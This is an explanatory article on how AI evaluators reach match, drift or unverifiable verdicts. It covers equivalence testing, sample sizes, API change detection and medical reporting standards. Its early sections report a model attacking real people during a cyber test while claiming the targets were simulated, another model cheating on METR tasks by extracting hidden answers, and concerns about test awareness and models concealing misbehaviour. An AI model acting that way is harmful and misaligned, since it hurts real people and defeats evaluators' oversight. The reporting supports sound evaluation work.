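The institute was testing the hacking skills of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

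The institute's researchers then ran simulated copies of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who discarded every run in which the model suspected a simulation could have missed an attack on a real person.

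A clean test result can be much weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose a misaligned model recognises most tests and misbehaves in only 5% of them, while an acceptable model misbehaves in 0.1%. A clean result is then almost as likely from the misaligned model as from the acceptable one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95), so it is almost no evidence of safety. A bad result is 50 times as likely from the misaligned model (0.05/0.001). If the model can recognise the test, "unverifiable" is a sensible verdict on a clean result, but it is not a good reason to ignore a bad one.

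Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with the next model, Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Behaviour in the simulation clearly drifted for the better, but whether it improved as much outside the simulation depends on the cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

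Settling that would require measuring how much awareness changes behaviour, but developers more often publish how common awareness is. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and had a judge score each transcript of its automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The direction matters because the audit's results will look too good if the model becomes more careful in a test, and too bad if it becomes more reckless because it thinks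 nothing is real. Mythos 5's reasoning about simulated targets suggests that the second effect is a real possibility. The 43% figure is therefore a good reason to doubt the audit's results, but nobody can use it to correct them.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can also fail because the model breaks the test's rules. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

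A time horizon measures task length in human working time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure for estimating it. METR gives the agent more than a hundred software tasks, with six runs at each, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. One way to write such a curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

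where *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A time horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. It usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

A strong model solves most of the short tasks, so the estimate of *h* depends heavily on the longest ones, and a few runs scored differently can move it a long way. On METR's standard test set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

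| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. When METR's reviewers rescored GPT-5.4 earlier for similar reasons, its estimate only halved. The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because dropping the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

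Each of the three ways to handle a cheating run can bias the result. Scoring it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Dropping the run biases the result if the model cheats more often on tasks it finds hard. Medical reporting standards have rules about excluded results because exclusions can cause this kind of bias. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

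Although its measurement failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not significantly ahead of the best existing models. It based this on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR therefore did not think the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. The extra scores came from the company under assessment, and the trend, though a fair guide to ordinary new models, is a poor guide to a model that breaks from it, which is the kind an evaluator most needs to notice. Readers can easily see these limits because METR reported the failed measurement and the judgement separately and gave the grounds for each.

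METR also found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents that the company then shared, which suggested to METR that more dangerous tendencies would also have been noticed. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that traditional testing before release cannot check for this, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A cleaner result alone would therefore not tell METR whether a later model behaved better or had learned to hide its misbehavior.

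OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

Some press coverage of the non-verdict was accurate. In July 2026, eWeek stated in its headline that the result depended on scoring. It gave both the 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures and explained that the higher one was beyond the range METR considers reliable. It helped that METR had published all three estimates. If METR had published only the estimate from its standard method, journalists would have had one number and no sign of a problem with it.

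### When the tasks are too easy

Apart from cheating, the difficulty of METR's tasks also limits what it can measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page on May 8, 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model reaches that limit, METR can conclude only that its time horizon is at least 16 hours, because there are too few harder tasks to show where the model would start to fail.

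A lower bound is informative, but showing that a model cannot do something dangerous takes an upper bound. METR had been able to give one six months earlier, in November 2025, when it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

By June 2026, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures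 of success in an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and it said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. It cited the large increase in the model's capabilities, not any evaluator's failure to reach a conclusion. It released Mythos 5 to the general public as Fable 5, with stronger safeguards.

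Evaluators sometimes publish nothing when they can't reach a conclusion. METR publishes a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it trusts, and in the spring of 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases, so readers can't tell whether it never measured a missing model, is still working on it, or measured it and didn't trust the result. Only the last would be a reason for concern about the model or the test.

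The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. One new task was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, so evaluators cannot yet simply have the models write the harder tests. MIT Technology Review also noted that people had often misinterpreted the original time-horizon chart because its measures were complex, so readers may misunderstand even a successful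 measurement.

### Conclusions that readers cannot check

Some of the gaps in outside testing in the second half of 2026 came from limited access to models or evidence. Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The system card for Mythos 5.2, two months later, again includes testing by the institute.

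METR (2026) states that its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a small number of its own tests.

In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 using five tasks and considered whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

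Anthropic was less specific about what outside testing showed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development, and adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". That is a weak claim, because a test too small to detect a doubling would also be consistent with there being none. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions that METR and another evaluator tested the model before release. A customer who read only the post could easily assume that METR had checked whether the model was safe. The UK institute's statement that its tests are not safety certificates guards against this misreading, but only for people who see it.

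METR's most ambitious attempt to get better evidence was an exercise at Anthropic from August to October 2026, in which the company shared extensive non-public data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together. METR's conclusions were therefore uncertain even with the full evidence, and outsiders could not check how well that evidence supported them.

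An evaluator can be confident on one question and undecided on another. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single label such as "low risk" would have hidden the disagreement about the threshold.

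The exercise also made METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 out of date by the time it appeared in November. In it, METR (2026) says it is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. These observations date from September 23, before METR had finished the larger assessment, and METR directs readers to the newer report for its broader view.

Readers interpreted the newer report differently. Newsroom America described it as a heavily redacted study claiming that AI "might be" doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and reported that it had sparked fears of runaway self-improvement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 1.9 times the normal pace, and potentially up to 3 times. He tentatively accepts that the risk from misalignment is still low, but objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not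 crossed its threshold for risks from automated research. Given the estimate, he wanted the precautions to start. If the test is whether AI has doubled the pace of development, as the Opus 5.5 card suggests, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

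## How can a tool decide between match, drift and unverifiable?

An evaluator can decide before testing what to report if an estimate's range crosses a threshold, as METR's did, and a program can then apply the rule without further judgement. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the reference and the tolerance.
2. Check the preconditions, such as whether the requests reach the right model and whether the scorer recognises a harmful answer. If a check fails, report "unverifiable" and give the reason.
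3. Run the test and count the results.
4. Compute an interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well.
5. Report a match if the whole interval is inside the tolerance, drift if the whole interval is outside it, and "unverifiable" otherwise.

Step 2 needs care because a broken test can easily produce a false match. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked whether small changes to the format of benchmark questions altered two open models' scores. One change relabelled the answer options, but their newer scoring program never read the new labels. On two of the benchmarks, the prompts before and after the change were therefore identical for every question, and the models would have looked perfectly stable. A later repair to the same software introduced another fault, which made the measured effect of rewording exactly zero on a third benchmark.

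Changes in scoring can also produce false drift. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text, and the model's score on a set of maths problems went from 23% to 57%. An evaluator who switched filters between two tests would have reported drift in a model that had not changed.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the bank's model declares that it complies with 2% of harmful requests. The bank sets a tolerance of one percentage point, so any rate from 1% to 3% counts as a match. If the tool observes a rate of *p̂* in *n* independent requests, a 90% interval for the underlying rate is approximately

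$$\hat{p} \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

| Harmful answers observed | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% of 10,000 | 1.9% to 2.3% | Match |
| 3.8% of 10,000 | 3.5% to 4.1% | Drift |
| 2.0% of 200 | 0.7% to 4.5% | Unverifiable |

The last row uses an exact method because the formula is unreliable with only four harmful answers. The observed rate in that row equals the declared rate, but it is the only one of the three results that supports no conclusion. A model that complied with 4% of harmful requests, twice the declared rate, would produce four or fewer harmful answers in 200 requests almost one time in ten.

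### Why "no difference found" is not a match

Many evaluators instead treat the model as unchanged if the difference between the new result and the reference isn't statistically significant. This kind of test assumes there is no difference unless the data strongly contradict that assumption. Small samples rarely provide such strong evidence, so this rule rewards evaluators for collecting less data.

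*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined a test that compares a service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model to find out whether the provider has secretly substituted a cheaper one. When the substitute was a compressed version of a smaller model, the test detected it less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is how often it would falsely flag the genuine model. A result of "no difference detected" would therefore have given a customer almost no evidence that they were getting the right model.

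Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The evaluator assumes that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and reports a match only if the data reject this. Drug researchers were using the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, by 1987 to judge whether two products deliver the same amount of a drug to the body. For the bank, one test has to reject the possibility that the true rate is 1% or lower, and the other has to reject the possibility that it is 3% or higher:

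$$\frac{\hat{p}-0.01}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.03-\hat{p}}{SE} > 1.645$$

*SE* is the standard error, the square root in the interval formula. With 2.1% of 10,000, the two values are 7.7 and 6.3, so both tests succeed easily. With 2.0% of 200, both values are about 1.0, so both tests fail.

Passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% chance of error, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end. The true rate can't be below 1% and above 3% at once, so the chance of a false match is still at most about 5%.

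A tool can report a match even when the difference is statistically significant. If the bank observed a rate of 2.3% in a sample of 10,000, the interval would run from 2.05% to 2.55%. The model almost certainly doesn't comply at exactly the declared rate, but the difference is well within the tolerance the bank had set. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, four models scored differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 percentage points. The paper calls their scores "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" because its tolerance was 10 points.

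### Who chooses the tolerance?

A 10-point tolerance suits a comparison of puzzle scores, but it is far too wide for the bank, whose declared rate is only 2%. No formula gives the right tolerance, because it depends on how much a change would matter to the people relying on the model. Developers often don't state a tolerance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one that stores its weights less precisely to save memory) performs as well as the original, and found that none stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

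The choice of tolerance can decide the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs using a standard measure of prediction error. Five pairs counted as equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02, and all ten did at 0.03. An evaluator who chose the tolerance after seeing the data could have reported either result.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a main tolerance of 5 points and also reports results at 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest tolerance at which the data would support equivalence. For the bank, 2.1% of 10,000 would support a tolerance as small as 0.34 points, while 2.0% of 200 would support nothing smaller than about 2.5. Publishing this number lets customers with stricter or looser needs draw their own conclusions. But if the verdict is to trigger an action, someone still has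 to fix a tolerance before the test. Otherwise, a supplier can look at the number and decide that it is close enough.

### How many trials does a clear verdict take?

The table below gives the approximate share of tests that would end as "unverifiable" if the model's true rate were exactly the declared 2%.

| Requests sent | Tolerance of 0.5 points | 1 point | 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
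| 1,000 | Nearly all | 55% | 10% |
| 2,000 | Nearly all | 10% | Under 1% |
| 5,000 | 40% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many requests. For an 80% chance of a match, the bank needs about 1,700 requests with a tolerance of one point and about 6,700 with a tolerance of half a point.

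A model can also be within the tolerance but close to the 3% limit. If its true rate is 2.8%, the interval has to fit into the remaining 0.2 points, and the tool needs about 42,000 requests for an 80% chance of reporting a match. At exactly 3%, no number of requests would settle the question, so some unverifiable verdicts are unavoidable.

These figures treat the reference as an exact number. If the reference is an earlier version's behaviour, the evaluator has to measure that as well, and can save many trials by sending the same questions to both versions. The sample size then depends on *d*, the share of questions that only one of the two versions gets right. For a tolerance *m*, Singh uses

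$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh took typical values of *d* from 1,707 published comparisons, each between an original model and a compressed version on one benchmark. An evaluator would typically need 1,855 questions to establish equivalence within two points, or 7,722 if the two versions answered separate samples. Harder questions don't necessarily require larger samples. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needs 749, while the easier general-knowledge test MMLU needs 2,164, because compression changes results more often on MMLU.

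Singh's sample sizes are somewhat too small. They are meant to give two equally accurate versions an 80% chance of passing both tests, but the formula includes the risk of failing one test and omits the risk of failing the other. The actual chance of passing both is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes nearly 40% more questions.

In the same data, the original and the compressed model matched exactly on overall score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A bank that cares about individual customers' answers should therefore set a tolerance for *d* as well as for the overall score.

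### Testing until the answer is clear

The bank can test in batches and stop once the interval is entirely inside or outside the tolerance, so it doesn't have to guess the right sample size in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald pioneered this approach, known as sequential analysis, for quality control in the 1940s.

The main danger is that every look at the data is another chance to be wrong. If the tool computed an ordinary 90% interval after each batch and stopped at the first clear answer, its error rate would exceed the 5% it was designed for. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among a fixed number of looks. With five looks, at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 requests, the bank would use 98% intervals, which leave 1% at each end.

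Under this plan, a model with a true rate of 2% would get a match verdict within 4,000 requests more than 95% of the time. A model at 3.8% would get a drift verdict within 8,000 requests about 90% of the time. A model at 2.8% would usually still be unverifiable after all 16,000. Sequential testing settles the easy cases with fewer requests and leaves more for the hard ones, although some of those will stay unresolved.

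The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released an open-source tool, optstop, that stops testing a question or group of questions once the interval is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). If neither happens, the test completes all its planned runs (AISI, *Optimal stopping*). In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned runs each, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Stopping early changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

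A narrow interval does not guarantee a clear verdict, because optstop does not check where the interval lies relative to any tolerance. The trials used a width of five percentage points, but the bank's tolerance range is only two points wide. An interval of nearly five points could never fit inside that range, so the tool could stop while the verdict was still unverifiable. The bank would have to choose a width well below two points, and even then a rate close to 3% could produce an interval that crosses the limit.

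If the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop by default treats the interval as five times as wide as it is, so that testing continues and rare events have more chance to appear. This is a sensible safeguard for very rare harms, but it would not apply to the bank's 2%. In one simulation, intervals with a nominal confidence level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so a three-way verdict based on such intervals would be wrong more often than its stated error rate.

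Pilditch's own validation left three of the nine settings "undecided", or unverifiable, with a tolerance of 0.02 for the effect of stopping early. Two had too little information, and both passed when Pilditch widened the tolerance to 0.05. The third was undecided because the analysis compared averages while the tool estimated the most common score, so more data of the same kind might not have helped.

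### Reasons for an unverifiable verdict

The evaluator has to give the reason for an "unverifiable" verdict, because readers can't tell from the verdict alone whether to wait for more data or give up on the test.

| Reason | Example | Would more trials help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few data | Four harmful answers in 200 requests | Yes, unless the true rate is very close to a limit |
| Invalid test conditions | METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules of the test | Not until somebody fixes the test |
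| No access or no stated reference | A supplier calls a compressed model "equivalent" without giving a tolerance | No, because the supplier has to provide what is missing |
| A property the method cannot reach | A hidden objective that the model conceals perfectly | No, because every result would look the same |

The reasons for an unverifiable verdict also differ in who is responsible. An evaluator can usually fix a small sample or a faulty scorer, but only the supplier can grant access or state a reference. If a tool reported all four the same way, a supplier that refused access would look no worse than one whose evaluator had run out of time.

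One test can have several of these problems at once. If the bank sent 200 requests to a model that recognised them as a test, sending 10,000 more would narrow the interval without improving the evidence. A tool should therefore report every reason that applies. Otherwise, the reader may pay for more data and get the same verdict.

### Published schemes

Researchers have published several schemes with more than two verdicts in 2026, mostly for checks that don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The schemes differ in how they treat a check that reaches no conclusion.

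*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) proposes an audit for record systems, such as a database of legal rules that AI agents have to follow. The audit checks whether the software follows the system's declared policy on when two records refer to the same thing. The verdict is "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate". Case gives an indeterminate system the same standing as one that nobody has examined. Privacy rules and trade secrets often prevent a full audit, and counting an indeterminate result as a pass "would let an unexaminable system present as a conformant one".

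Case also proves that new information can overturn a pass even if the system stays the same, and it describes a pass as "a statement about a history, not a certificate about a store". Suppose a database holds three versions of a rule, each with its own identifier. If nothing on file connects them, the declared policy treats them as three separate rules, and the audit passes. Somebody then adds the missing history, which shows that the three are edits of one rule with the same content. The declared policy now treats them as one rule, so the separate identifiers are an error and the verdict becomes "fail".

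A match verdict on an AI model similarly depends on its reference. If the developer found a mistake in its tests and corrected the declared rate from 2% to 4%, the bank's result of 2.1% in 10,000 would change from match to drift. Every verdict should therefore include the version of the reference used.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests whether an AI research agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. Fresh agents receive the same starting information but no experimental results, and if any of them reaches the same score, the claim is "refuted". The other verdicts are "pass", "inconclusive" and "not evaluated". Every inconclusive verdict must include one of two reasons, "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty".

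Both reasons came up when the researchers applied the protocol to agents built on DeepSeek models. In two tasks, none of 96 fresh agents matched the original result. This put a 99% upper bound of 4.7% on their chance of success, below the protocol's 5% limit, so both claims passed the main check. An optional further check tested whether truthful experimental feedback had helped. In one task, a protected file had changed during a run, so the audit was incomplete. In the other, the interval from −0.095 to 0.129 was partly outside the tolerance of ±0.10, as happened with the bank's 200 requests.

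Under the protocol, a single success by a fresh agent refutes the claim, even if such successes are rare enough to meet the 5% limit. If the true success rate were 1%, an audit with 96 attempts would find at least one success 62% of the time, so two honest audits of the same claim would disagree nearly half the time. Ning and colleagues accept this because one success proves that another route to the result exists, but "refuted" doesn't mean the route is easy to find.

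Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, stresses that evidence of a discrepancy is different from having no evidence. In hardware attestation, a security chip signs a measurement of the software on a machine, and a verifier compares it with an approved value. The result is "attested" if the two agree and "contested" if they don't. The draft internet standard behind the scheme has a separate tier, "none", for cases where the verifier reaches no conclusion. Sokolov's terms for the machine don't include a label for this tier, although "indeterminate" is available for the separate question of whether somebody authorised an action.

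Sokolov's third label for the machine, "expired", covers evidence too old to rely on, even if it once matched. AI evaluators could use the same label for an old match that nobody has rechecked.

Li and colleagues draw the finest distinctions among results that support no conclusion. They call a result "confirmatory" only if it passes all six checks in their gate. They applied the gate to ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three were "ineligible" because the method didn't suit the benchmark, and three were "scorer-unvalidated" because nobody had checked the scoring program properly. Two failed a numerical check, and two were "exploratory". Li and colleagues object to labelling all of these "inconclusive", because each needs a different response, such as narrowing the scope or validating the scorer.

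None of the ten was confirmatory, but that isn't evidence against the benchmarks, because two of the six checks existed only as proposals and so nothing could have passed. Each combination also gets only one main label, chosen by a fixed order of priority, although the researchers list some of the other problems separately.

| Scheme | Agreement | Disagreement | No conclusion | What the researchers tried it on |
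|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Pass | Fail | Indeterminate | Invented examples |
| Ning and colleagues | Pass | Refuted | Inconclusive, not evaluated | Research agents using DeepSeek models |
| Sokolov (machine check) | Attested | Contested | Expired | A software imitation of a security chip |
| Li and colleagues | Confirmatory-selective | Confirmatory-non-selective | Ineligible, scorer-unvalidated, failed, exploratory | Two small open models on five benchmarks |

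Only two of these schemes have involved a real AI model, and in both cases the researchers audited their own work. Ning and colleagues state that their passes are local decisions and that a formal certificate would need an independent authority. Sokolov used a made-up code instead of a measurement of a real model. The trials show that software can apply such rules, but not how the rules would work with an uncooperative supplier.

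### Has the model behind the interface changed?

Customers usually access a commercial model through an API, an interface that returns answers without showing what produced them. A match is of little use if the provider then changes the model, and repeating a 10,000-request test every day would be expensive.

Spot checks take fewer resources but are hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function. Its code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign that the model had silently changed. It may have, but an unchanged model could easily produce the same results, because models often answer the same request differently.

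Statistical methods allow for this randomness. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples of text, one from the API and one from a reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use much less text. They send the single letter "x", request a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and record the log probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together. The method therefore compares averages over two sets of replies:

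$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)}-\bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *T* is the number of different tokens observed, and the two values of *ā* are token *i*'s average log probability in each set. To judge whether *S* is too large to be due to chance, the researchers shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ by at least as much.

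The method scored an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while the other two methods would cost $332 and $146.

The researchers then monitored 189 real API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, a far more realistic trial than any of the verdict schemes has had. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. Nobody confirmed any of the changes, so the method's false alarm rate in real use is unknown. The paper reports that two providers did not reply and two declined to give details.

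Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although Ristea and Mavroudis later found dozens of different fingerprint codes behind single OpenAI model names. The two studies covered different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues used a strict threshold for reporting a change. Still, the contrast suggests that many new codes may reflect changes that barely affect the model's answers.

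A change detector cannot replace the three-way rule because it looks for any change at all, with no tolerance, so a harmless software update can set it off. An alarm is a good reason to repeat the behavioural test, and only that test can establish drift. If there is no alarm, the earlier match probably still applies, since the method is sensitive to very small changes. But it can miss some changes, such as a setting that shortens long replies without affecting the first token.

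Providers can also make the check impossible. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token version of the test there. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test requests and send them to the genuine model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method meant to detect changes cheaply without special access, which would help where log probabilities are missing. Until customers have such a method, a tool should report many of these services as unverifiable for lack of access.

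## How do medical reporting standards treat indeterminate results?

A medical test result that is neither positive nor negative is called indeterminate. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers have reported rates of up to 40% for some tests. Medical journals have had common rules for reporting indeterminate results since 2003, when two dozen of them published the first Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised the standards into a 30-item checklist for studies of medical test accuracy.

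In such a study, researchers give the test to a group of patients and compare the results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out whether each patient has the disease. A reference standard is meant to show what is true of the patient, whereas the reference behind a match verdict, a developer's claim or an earlier version's behaviour, is only a point of comparison for the model.

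### What STARD requires

Three items on the checklist matter most here. Under item 12, authors define the categories or cut-offs they used to sort results, explain why they chose them, and state whether they did so in advance. Cohen and colleagues explain that authors who choose a cut-off after seeing the data may pick the one that makes the test look best, especially in small studies, and that later studies may then fail to repeat the result. They give the example of a bowel-cancer test study that used a cut-off of 50 ng/ml because the Dutch screening programme was expected to use it. An AI evaluator can guard against the same problem by fixing a tolerance before testing.

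Under item 15, authors state how they handled indeterminate results from either the test or the reference standard. Cohen and colleagues encourage them always to report the number of such results and the reasons for them, because a test that often fails has limited use even if it is otherwise accurate. Item 16 sets the same requirement for missing data, where nobody recorded a result. In one heart-scan study, data were missing for three blood vessels, and the authors analysed the results once without those vessels and once assuming the scan had got them wrong.

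STARD does not prescribe a method for handling indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, explains in its guidance page *15. Indeterminate results* that such guidelines do not prescribe how researchers should design or conduct a study. The page gives the example of an appendicitis study that counted every indeterminate result as an error. The study would also have met item 15 if it had excluded patients with indeterminate results and reported doing so.

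A newer guideline, STARD-AI, covers medical tests that use AI, such as software that reads scans. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, its 2021 protocol, argued that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms was hard to judge or compare because it had appeared without AI-specific reporting rules. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the guideline in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, which adds AI-specific items to the STARD list. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines, and Consensus in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the extra length could put authors off and that the guideline lacks detailed instructions for them.

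STARD-AI applies when an AI system makes the diagnosis. In a safety evaluation, the AI system is in the patient's position, so STARD's general rules about indeterminate results are more useful than what STARD-AI adds to them.

### Different kinds of inconclusive result

In 1987, Simel and colleagues divided results that are neither positive nor negative into three classes, which Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, quote:

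- An *uninterpretable* result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard for an adequate test, such as a contaminated urine sample.
- An *intermediate* result has a likelihood ratio between those of a negative and a positive result.
- An *indeterminate* result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it leaves the probability of disease where it was.

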